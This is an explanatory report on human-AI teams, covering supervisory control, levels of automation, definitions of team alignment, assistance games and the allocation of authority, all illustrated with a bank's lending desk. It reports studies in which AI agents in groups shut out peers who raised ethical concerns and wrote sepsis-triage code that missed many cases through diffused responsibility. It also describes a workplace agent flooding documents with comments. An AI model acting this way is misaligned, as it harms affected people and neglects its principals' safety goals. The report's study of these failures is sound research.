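# Human-AI Teams: When They Count as Aligned and Who Is Responsible Within Them

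## Human-AI teams and supervisory control

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems working on a shared task, where what each achieves depends on what the others do. Examples include pilots working with flight automation and programmers working with AI agents that write code for them. Engineers began to study these arrangements in the 1970s, largely for aircraft and undersea vehicles, and much of today's vocabulary comes from that work. The subject matters for AI safety because a person and a machine can each pass tests separately and still produce bad results together.

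For example, at a bank's lending desk, an AI model screens each loan application and recommends approving or refusing it. A loan officer sees the recommendation and decides. The bank uses the model and employs the officer, and both act on its behalf, so the bank is their principal. The decisions affect the applicants, who have no say in the arrangement.

Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 past applications and finds 50 wrong recommendations (the numbers are invented). An officer who accepts every recommendation passes on all 50 errors. A careful officer might catch 40 of them but wrongly reverse 10 good recommendations, which leaves 20 errors. An officer who goes by hunches might catch 10 and reverse 60 good ones, which leaves 100. The model and its test score are the same in all three cases. Testing the officers alone would not be enough to predict the team's errors either, since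 someone who judges files well unaided may judge them differently after seeing a recommendation. An error count also omits where the errors fall, and 20 wrong refusals in one neighbourhood are a different outcome from 20 scattered across a city.

### Teammate or tool

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review that an American expert committee wrote with military operations in mind, takes its definition of a team from psychology. A team is an interdependent group whose members each have their own roles and responsibilities and pursue a particular goal together. An AI system can belong to one if it takes on a role and can work interdependently with the others, which also requires some autonomy in how it carries out its part. Under this definition, an infantry soldier does not form a team with the gun, helmet and map they rely on, and neither do several people who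 separately report to and take orders from a superior officer. The National Academies add that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances, and the problem at the lending desk is an example of this.

The loan model passes this test only weakly. It has a role, and the officer's decision depends on its output, but its output does not depend on anything the officer does that day. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) call this sequential interdependence, meaning that one member must act before the other can. They distinguish it from pooled work, where members contribute without interacting; reciprocal work, where two members go back and forth; and intensive work, where everybody interacts at once.

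Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments on "human-AI teams" by such features and found five main clusters with little in common. In 18 of the experiments, the person accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, much as the loan officer does. In others, a person and an AI played on the same side in a video game. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings transfer safely between such different set-ups. That seems right, because an experiment on scoring goals together is poor evidence about lending.

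The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". He argues that designers may be unable to deliver a perfect teammate, however appealing the idea, and that users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances" because these terms make it clear that the machine serves human goals and that people remain in control. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) connects his position to responsibility, arguing that talk of teammates suggests the group shares agency, which makes it unclear who answers for a result.

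The committee considered this objection but continued to describe humans and AI systems as teams. It replied that armed forces already work with dogs and sea mammals, so being on a team does not imply being human. It does not imply equal authority either, since who controls whom is a separate design choice. The committee argued that people who think of a human and an AI as a team will attend to coordination and to how each can back up the other, and that more capable machines need more coordination. It conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates.

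The two sides disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both want people in charge, and the committee itself called it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. Field evidence supports that warning. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that developers had placed in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. The agent had its own account in chats, documents and code repositories, acted without waiting for requests, and had instructions to be friendly and sociable. One of the 17 users interviewed said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." Another user's team gave the agent a name and female pronouns. Because the researchers recruited both enthusiasts and critics, the interviews cannot show how common either reaction is. But much of the resistance to the agent as a teammate concerned its emoji, jokes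 and praise, and a designer can remove all of those without changing how the work is divided. Shneiderman's point is therefore a stronger objection to the persona than to the functional definition, which is what matters for the lending desk.

### The supervisory control model

Engineers pictured the relationship as closer to a chain of command. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy) describes supervisory control as the human activity of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. In an early application, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined how a person could direct a remote underwater vehicle and its manipulator arms.

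Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, sets out the four parts of the supervisory control model in a series of diagrams. The human supervisor is at the top and has the objectives. The supervisor uses a human-interactive computer, which accepts instructions in terms a person finds natural. Below it, one or more task-interactive computers carry out the instructions. The controlled process, such as a vehicle or a reactor, is at the bottom.

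Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), describes how the upper computer interprets the person's instruction and passes it to the lower computer, which is close to the process and makes continual corrections. The upper computer also turns signals about the state of the process into a display that the person can read. This arrangement has two loops. On an airliner, the automation continuously adjusts the controls to hold an altitude (the inner loop), while the pilot glances at the instruments now and then and sometimes enters a new altitude (the outer loop). The inner loop needs no human attention from moment to moment, which makes the scheme attractive when the link to the machine is slow or when one person has many machines to look after.

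Sheridan gives the supervisor six jobs:

- plan the task
- instruct the computer
- monitor the automatic execution
- notice when the machine has failed or finished
- intervene, by taking manual control or reprogramming
- learn from experience

People do some of these badly, monitoring above all, but as a description of the job the list has lasted well.

The loan officer is not a supervisor in this sense, because the loan model only gives advice. Sheridan separates the part of a system that executes commands from the part that answers questions and gives advice. He calls the advisory part a decision aid and compares it to an organisation's research staff. The advisory programs of his day, for medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, were decision aids like the loan model, and he did not count their use as supervisory control. The officer would become a supervisor if the bank let the software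 approve small loans by itself and asked the officer to set the rules and watch the results.

Working with a present-day coding agent is supervisory control from the start. The developer states a goal, and the agent turns it into steps, edits files and runs tests. The codebase is the controlled process. But one AI model often does the work of both of Sheridan's computers, the one that takes instructions and the one that executes them, so an engineer can no longer inspect the two parts separately.

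### Levels of automation and the four functions

The usual measure of how much a person has handed over to a machine is a ten-point scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised in their undersea work. The table follows the simplified version in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) and adds the lending desk.

| Level | What the computer does | At the lending desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The officer reads the file unaided |
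| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows all possible loan terms |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two suitable offers |
| 4 | Suggests one | "Refuse" appears beside the file |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The officer clicks and the letter goes out |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
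| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer receives a notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer can look refusals up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The officer receives notice of some refusals |
| 10 | Decides and acts without the person | There is no officer |

The loan model is at level 4, or at level 5 if the officer's click also sends the letter. A coding agent's level can change from task to task. It works at level 5 if it must wait for approval before each command, and at level 7 if it edits freely and then reports its changes. The same agent may edit files on its own but wait for permission before it releases anything to customers.

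Critics have complained, among other things, that the scale's single number hides too much. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) responded by separating four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work.

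Inagaki illustrates the functions mostly from the cockpit:

- **Acquiring information.** Sensors collect data and software filters them. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the system may hold back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches a certain height, for instance 400 feet, so the pilots do not hear it at once.
- **Analysing information.** A terrain-warning system combines the aircraft's position with a map database and colours the ground ahead red, amber or green according to its height.
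- **Selecting a decision.** When a collision threatens, another system tells the pilots to climb. They should begin within five seconds, but may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. That is level 4.
- **Carrying it out.** The collision system cannot move the controls. In aviation the level of action automation is generally low, and Inagaki wonders whether it should always be. Near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 responded at once to a terrain warning but did not retract a speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. In Inagaki's judgement an automatic retraction could have prevented it.

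On this scheme the lending desk is more automated than "the officer decides" suggests. Software fetches the credit record and turns it into a score with little or no human help, so the first two functions are near the top of the scale, and only the decision is at level 4. The officer is much like a pilot who has not heard the bell. If the software never fetched a document showing that the applicant had repaid an old debt, the officer's freedom to overrule is of little use on that file. A coding agent is highly automated on all of the first three functions, because it selects which files to read, works out what is wrong and settles on a fix. If the developer keeps any control, it is mainly over the fourth function.

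### In the loop, on the loop, sharing and trading

A person is in the loop when the action waits for that person's decision. A person on the loop has weaker control. The National Academies use "on the loop" for systems that run so fast, or at such volume, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person can still switch the automation off or change how it behaves. For example, an officer on the loop might study recent refusals and adjust the threshold for approval, which would help later applicants but come too late for those already refused.

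Levels 2 to 5 keep a person in the loop, at least formally, and levels 7 to 9 put the person on the loop at best. Level 6 could be either, depending on how much time the person has to veto each decision. The officer can make a real decision on each refusal with a day to veto 30, but not with a minute to veto 3,000.

In Inagaki's account, which follows Sheridan, a person and a computer share control when they work on one function at the same time. The computer may extend what the person can do, as power steering does, or reduce the person's effort, as a lane-keeping system does by nudging the wheel. They may also split the function, with the driver steering while the computer maintains the speed.

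A person and an automated system trade control when each performs the whole function at different times. Pilots usually handle both the course and the climb at take-off, often give both to the automation during cruise, and may take one back for the landing. The lending desk would trade control if the bank switched on automatic decisions whenever the queue grew past a day's work and returned them to the officer once the queue cleared. Trading control requires a rule for when to switch and a person or system to apply it, and the argument over final authority starts with these choices.

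### From autopilots to agents

Sheridan and his colleagues were thinking of machines whose possible behaviors an engineer could list. An autopilot, for example, holds the altitude the pilot enters, using methods its designers fixed in advance, and it works the same way from one month to the next.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 differ on each count. An agent chooses its steps as it goes and revises them in response to what it finds, so its path is not set when the person gives the instruction. It produces fluent explanations and plans whose factual basis is hard to check. It may also change between sessions, through a model update, a new tool or its stored memory of earlier conversations. The first difference affects two of Sheridan's six jobs, because the supervisor no longer does all the planning and cannot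 monitor the machine by comparing its progress with a known plan. The last undermines a third job, learning, because experience with an older version may mislead. The paper's argument is theoretical and is not tested by experiment, but the workplace study has cases that fit it. The agent there treated differences between successive versions as errors and left so many comments on shared documents that developers lost part of a morning to the notifications. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bug reports. One user compared the agent to an intern taking orders from nine people, whereas Sheridan's basic diagram has one supervisor.

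Tsamados and colleagues (2024) conclude that control is better understood as something several human and artificial agents produce together than as supervision by humans alone. This is a plausible description of a busy software team, but it doesn't settle who is allowed to stop the work.

Suppose the bank replaced its loan model with an agent that decides which documents to request, contacts employers and writes a recommendation. The officer would still accept or reject the recommendation, so the arrangement would remain at level 4. But the officer's file would now depend on a series of earlier choices that no one at the bank had made, and the agent might make them differently for the next applicant.

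## What it means for a team to be aligned

People usually apply the word "aligned" to a single AI system, meaning that it does what the people it works for want. At the lending desk, it has to describe an officer and a software agent together. It could mean at least four things, and the same team can be aligned in one sense but not in another. For now, this section assumes that the bank, as principal, wants profitable loans made within the law.

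- Separate alignment: each member, judged alone, acts as the principal would want.
- Compatible goals: no member pursues a goal that conflicts with another member's.
- Joint service: what the members do together serves the principal.
- Robust service: what they do together serves the principal, and would still do so if one member made a mistake or conditions changed.

Engineers mostly test for separate alignment, and often only on the machine's side. *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026), a position paper about software teams, defines alignment as the degree to which an AI teammate's possible actions, outputs and constraints match human expectations and the project's constraints. Engineers can check this before work begins by reading the agent's specification and prompts. According to the paper, they have to watch the team at work to measure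 collaboration.

### Four cases at the lending desk

Suppose the bank uses the agent that collects documents and writes recommendations, while the officer still makes each decision. Here are four versions of that team:

- Shared prejudice: the officer avoids lending to one ethnic group, which is unlawful, and the agent has learned the same pattern from past decisions. They agree on every refusal.
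- Caught errors: the agent misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and the officer notices and corrects it every time.
- Missing check: officer and agent both aim at sound, lawful loans, and either would verify a payslip if working alone. But the agent leaves verification to the officer, who takes a tidy file as a sign that the agent has done it.
- Defiant officer: the officer tells the agent to recommend loans to friends above the bank's limit, and the agent complies.

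| Case | Separate alignment | Compatible goals | Joint service | Robust service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prejudice | No | Yes | No | No |
| Caught errors | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the checking would survive a change |
| Missing check | Yes | Yes | Until a forged payslip arrives | No |
| Defiant officer | No | Yes | No | No |

All four teams have compatible goals, so defining alignment as compatible goals doesn't distinguish the team that serves the bank from the other three. Separate alignment is a better definition, but it misclassifies two teams. It counts the team that catches its errors as misaligned, although the bank gets the decisions it wants, and it counts the team with the missing check as aligned, although that team doesn't serve the bank.

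An experiment on accuracy, which is different from alignment, shows the same gap between parts and whole. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes an AI system assembled from specialised components, each less accurate alone than a standard model. People working with this system made decisions that were up to 9% more accurate than those of people working with the standard model. The paper's explanation is that people's trust depends heavily on whether the AI agrees with them where they already feel confident. A bank that chose the model with the best solo accuracy would therefore have ended up with less accurate decisions.

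The missing check shows what robust service adds to joint service. While every payslip is genuine, the bank could go months without a bad loan, and those results would satisfy joint service even though the check was missing all along. The team that catches its errors has a similar weakness if it can do so only when one officer has enough time for each file.

No team can withstand every possible mistake, so a claim of robust service is informative only if it specifies which mistakes and changes it covers. The bank might ask that lending stay lawful when the officer is on leave, the queue triples or the developer updates the agent. According to Lou and colleagues, researchers who study team awareness distinguish the understanding that members share at one moment from the processes that preserve or erode it over time. These researchers assume that repetition helps because members correct their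 expectations as they go, but an update to the agent can make those corrections out of date.

### Measuring conflict between goals

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, turned compatibility into a number. Draw two members of a group at random: the group's misalignment is the probability that their goals conflict. If a group of *n* members splits into two camps of sizes *a* and *b* with mutually exclusive goals, the score is

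2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

A team of two members in conflict scores 2 × 1 × 1 / (2 × 1) = 1. A team of ten with one dissenter scores 2 × 1 × 9 / (10 × 9) = 0.2, and one split evenly scores about 0.56.

The dissenter's power has no effect on the score. A team of nine officers and one dissenting trainee scores 0.2, and so does a team of nine officers and one dissenting software system that issues every decision letter. Kierans and colleagues list among their assumptions that the model ignores hierarchy and power and that every member is equally likely to be drawn. They say some members could be weighted more heavily but advise against it, because they want the measure to help align AI more fairly. Leaving out power is reasonable when measuring disagreement across a large population, which the earlier model they adapted was built to do, but it is a serious omission for a team in which one member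 can overrule the rest.

A score of 0 means that the members' goals agree, whatever those goals are. The officer and agent who share a prejudice score 0, and so do the defiant officer and the compliant agent. If that agent refused to recommend the friends' loans, the bank would be better off but the pair's score would rise to 1, so a bank that tried to minimise the score would be training its agent not to object.

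### Assistance games

In joint service, the machine may not know what its principal wants, a problem that compatibility leaves out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this problem as what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises those probabilities as it observes the human's actions. Because the true value of θ determines the reward for both, the human has a reason to teach it to the robot, and the robot has a reason to learn it.

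In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If only her own items counted, she would do best to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expected her to make what she liked best would infer from two staples that θ was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and would make 90 more staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as one would alone need not be the best way to act in the pair.

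The game depends on strong assumptions about the human. She knows her own reward, it doesn't change during the game, and she and the robot share the same starting probabilities. The ideal solution is what the two could achieve by coordinating perfectly before she learns θ, and it requires her to play her part without error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. They also include only one human in the game, and mention groups of people with competing objectives only as a possible extension.

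Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a version in which the human chooses by a noisy estimate of what is good for her, though its starting model still gives her a single, complete scale of value. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the player was following. A simulated player working alone finished 71% of the house with about 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair finished 80% and the player needed 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. But the training relied on a model of how people play, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant with a poor model of people could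 perform badly with real ones.

Agreement on the reward doesn't make coordination easy. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a repeated game in which a human and an assistant want exactly the same thing, but the assistant sees only the human's actions. With ten possible human preferences and five actions on each side, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies. They found efficient learning methods that, over enough rounds, guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best fixed pair. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. These are worst-case results, and many real tasks will be easier.

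### Whom the team must serve

In an assistance game, the human player is also the principal. The same is true of the off-switch game, a variant about whether a machine should let a person turn it off. At the lending desk, the human player is the officer, an employee who knows only part of what the bank wants and may not want the same things. If the officer favours friends when making loans, an agent that learned its goal from the officer's behaviour would learn to favour them too.

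Developers already have to plan for this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It covers how Claude should be helpful to several "principals": Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and end users. The bank would be an operator and the officer a user. This report uses "principal" more narrowly. The officer can instruct the agent but isn't a principal in this sense, because the team doesn't lend on the officer's behalf. If we tested only whether the agent follows its user's instructions, the agent would pass in the case of the defiant officer.

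The applicants are a harder case, since they are neither members of the team nor its principal. If only the principal's wishes counted, an officer and agent who went along with a bank's wish to turn away an ethnic group would be a perfectly aligned team. But counting the applicants' wishes in the same way as the bank's would make every sound refusal a failure, since the applicant wanted the loan.

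In one example, Kierans and colleagues count the affected person, a customer, alongside a shop and its recommendation software. For groceries, where all three want roughly the same thing, misalignment is 0.09. For household goods, where the software pushes late-night impulse purchases that the customer regrets, it is 0.42. Leaving out the customer lowers the household figure to about 0.25, so much of the result depends on who is counted.

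Adding the applicants to the lending desk doesn't fix the measure, because the team can then score better by wronging more people. If an officer and an agent share an unlawful goal, adding one applicant who wants lawful treatment raises the score from 0 to 0.67. With 1,000 such applicants, the score falls to 0.004, because two randomly drawn parties will almost always be applicants who agree with each other.

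A more workable approach gives the team duties to the applicants without making their wishes its goal. The team owes them lawful treatment and an accurate file, but not a loan. Joint service then means serving the principal within the limits set by the team's duties to the people it affects. This adds a second standard to the definition, without which a team could count as aligned while helping its employer break the law. Someone has to specify what that standard contains, though for lending, discrimination law already specifies part of it.

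### Aligned and merely effective teams

An effective team does its task well, but it is aligned only if doing so also serves the principal within those limits. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, measured effectiveness and alignment separately. They gave 12 tasks to a single AI agent and to "AI organizations", groups of agents with different roles working towards a common goal. Ten of the tasks involved writing consultancy proposals and drew on American enforcement cases. One was to propose how a regional bank could increase its market presence and profit margins. The lender Countrywide had tackled this problem with practices that led to a $335 million settlement over alleged discrimination.

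With the model Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations' consultancy proposals scored 0.55 higher than the single agent's on business value and 0.48 lower on adherence to Anthropic's published standards, both on scales from 0 to 1. An AI model graded the proposals, but human raters who judged 74 of them without knowing their source found the same pattern, rating the organizations' work at 0.38 for ethics and the single agent's at 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. In some runs, agents raised ethical concerns and the others stopped emailing them, which left a group of agents with compatible goals.

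The result depends on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy tasks but did not shrink in a news recommendation task. There was no gap with GPT-4.1 because the single agent scored about as low as the organization.

Agreement can also mislead when nobody is doing anything unethical. Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026), in *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, argue that a team whose members understand and agree with each other may settle quickly on a mediocre answer, while a team that struggles at first may explore more and find a better answer. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but it gives a bank another reason not to treat a low rate of disagreement between officer and agent as a sign of quality.

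### Sound agents in unsound teams

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause of the gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of nine agents, one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model and working without people. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the exercise if missed. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

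The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. Programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs the model wrote alone. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A bank could not have predicted either gap for Mythos Preview by testing the model alone or by testing a team on the other task.

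Whether a lower safety score is misalignment depends on what the principal wanted, and here the instructions asked for two incompatible things. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard, reasoning that it shows what an aligned decision-maker with the full picture would do. This standard is easy to accept for sepsis, since few hospitals would let patients die to stay within $1,000. It would be harder to accept in a task where the cheaper choice did less harm.

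The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. An AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. On average, single agents caught more of the sepsis cases by 24 percentage points, but this advantage shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. The adjustment can't prove that these behaviours caused the difference, and on the news task it worked consistently for only one model.

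The experiments with remedies are better evidence. Asking agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat did not reliably help either. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, helped more, though how much varied by model. Combining that with a written safety specification from the manager worked best, and on the sepsis task it brought teams of every model back to the single agent's level.

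In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each act for a different user, as if every officer at the bank had a personal agent and all the agents drew on one lending budget. They compared a team of agents with a single coordinator serving all the users, using 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a fully booked clinic, group orders and bookings, and a queue of software fixes before a deadline. The users existed only in the written scenarios.

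Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. In four out of five of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Adding a few instructions, mainly not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So a team doesn't have to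 do worse than a single agent. The right fix varied with the setting, and for group bookings it was a rule in the booking software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages.

The idea of joint service applies only loosely to this study, because no single principal has authority over all the users. Someone has to decide how much each user's request matters before anyone can judge whether the group did well. For the computing budget, the researchers assigned those values themselves. Even if each agent served its own user faithfully, the group could still waste most of what the agents shared.

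### From AI teams to mixed teams

The safest lesson for the lending desk is that good results for each member do not establish that the team is aligned. One clear counterexample would show this, and these studies contain many. The sizes of the gaps don't carry over, since one model's gap was 59 points on one task and 3 on another.

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) also provides direct evidence that people leave checks to machines. In the experiment, 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups uncovered nearly all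 of each board and took their time, so Cymek and colleagues suspect that those working with the robot looked at the boards less attentively. The sample was small and the experiment took place in a laboratory rather than a workplace, but it is an example of the missing check in which the second checker is a person.

It also gives a reason for caution about the remedy. The AI teams improved when one agent had explicit responsibility for the whole, but the students missed more even though they had been explicitly told to find what the robot had missed. An AI agent that neglects a test will often run it when told to, and a log will show whether it did. An officer can open every page of a file without taking in what is there, and a log would show only that the pages were opened.

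Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that to protect the whole system, a team member must know the overall safety goal and have the authority to act on it. Their safety lead could change files written by any coder. A loan officer usually can't change how the agent collects documents, so an officer who noticed that nobody was verifying payslips might only be able to refuse applications one at a time.

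## Who has the authority to decide

Authority is the recognised power to make or overrule a decision within a team. The loan officer has authority over each application but not over how the agent collects documents. Aviation engineers argued about how to divide authority between people and machines long before banks had to. Under their usual rule, human-centred automation, the human operator must remain the final authority, and only the operator may decide when a function passes between person and machine. Inagaki attributes this principle to Charles Billings and David Woods.

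### Final human authority

On the ten-level scale, the principle holds through level 5, where the machine acts only if a person approves, and fails at level 6, where it acts unless a person vetoes in time. The officer can block a refusal letter at either level, but at level 6 the machine no longer needs a human decision to act, so the letter also goes out if she is ill, distracted or behind with her files.

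There are good reasons for stopping at level 5. Computers fail because of faulty hardware, software errors and bad data, and an operator whose machine can take over by itself has to monitor it while doing their ordinary work. The law has also assumed that a person is in command. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, notes that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances.

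But some useful machines don't follow this rule. One system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control and flies the manoeuvre, which is level 6. A version that waited for approval wouldn't help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

A committee of the US National Research Council considered the same problem in air traffic control. It recommended a high level of automation for acquiring and analysing information but left most decisions to human controllers, with less automation where the risk was higher. Like the person at the lending desk, controllers keep authority over the decision but not over the information behind it.

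### When to shift a function

Adaptive automation moves functions between person and machine during operation, using criteria that its designers set in advance. A handover without such criteria doesn't count as adaptive. In one of Inagaki's examples, pilots have prepared an automatic landing when strong winds force them to switch to a runway that lacks the equipment for one, so they have to land by hand. This handover isn't based on criteria for whether the pilots will do the job better or have attention to spare.

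The simplest criterion for transferring authority is a critical event. The Aegis combat system on warships operates under a small set of rules. In one mode, the operator controls everything. In another, the system prepares the weapon but the operator must press the fire button. In a third, the ship defends itself without the operator, because the time to react may be too short for a person. At the lending desk, the event might be a queue longer than a day's work. Critical events are easy to program because they don't require a model of the operator's mental state, but the same queue may overwhelm one officer and not another.

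Researchers have proposed that a system could instead track the operator's heart rate, pupil size and task performance to keep workload near a suitable level. This approach adapts to the individual, but some people will object to the sensors, which can also be expensive or react to trivial fluctuations. The system may also respond too late, because it can detect a drop in performance only after it happens. A bank could do something similar without sensors by timing how long the officer spends on each file.

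Designers model the operator so that automation can step in before performance on the main task suffers. Some models compare a pilot's actions with scripts for known plans to infer what the pilot intends. Others treat the pilot as a single server with a queue of jobs, or predict which tasks will interfere with each other because both need the same resource, such as verbal attention. A good model may detect an early warning sign, such as worse performance on a minor task. Such models are hard to build, and a poor one will make the automation behave in ways that surprise the operator.

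Switching control too often is itself harmful. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) alternated a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance. A bank that returned decisions to the officer each time the queue fell just below the limit could have the same problem.

### Who should trigger the shift

A criterion doesn't settle whether the machine should act on it or only suggest a change. Laboratory experiments from the early 1990s, which Inagaki reviews, had mixed results. Participants did several tasks at once, typically tracking a target, monitoring a system and managing resources. Hancock, Arthur and Caird found that people managed resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves whether to automate the tracking. Hilburn and colleagues found a slight disadvantage when the computer made the switch.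 But Harris, Hancock and colleagues found that leaving the choice to people could be less beneficial when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly. They also found that tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to use it.

These results are compatible if people choose well only when they can foresee the extra work. William Rouse, who helped develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, had already given a reason to expect this. Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help, so the people who most need help are the least able to ask for it. For example, an officer with 300 files to finish by noon is unlikely to stop and look through the software's settings.

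Rouse's argument supports letting a machine start helping, but a machine can help without making the decision. When the queue grows, the software could start sorting documents without being asked and still leave every loan decision to the officer. Letting the software decide as well requires another argument, and the best one is about time.

By comparing expected losses in a model of an engine failure during take-off, Inagaki showed that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and above that speed should continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot may have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. The alert can be false, the pilot can misread it, and a late decision can be as harmful as a wrong one. Inagaki found that the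 pilot should decide when the aircraft is well below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these two cases, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

A designer who wanted to keep the pilot in charge throughout could change the display to read "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so the pilot would have less to interpret. In experiments, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with trading authority.

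Who should have authority also depends on what the designer wants to optimise. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) simulated the emergency procedure for a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the lowest mental workload. Level 5, the highest level at which the human has final authority, was best on neither measure.

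### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) examines the consequences of machine authority for an ordinary driver. In its example, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver, perhaps distracted, does not react. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself.

In their notation, U means that the situation is unsafe and NA that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks show the computer's conclusion, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it recognises an unsafe situation. If its judgements of the road and of the driver fail independently, automatic braking prevents an accident with probability

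P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA).

A warning prevents one with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver responds | warning).

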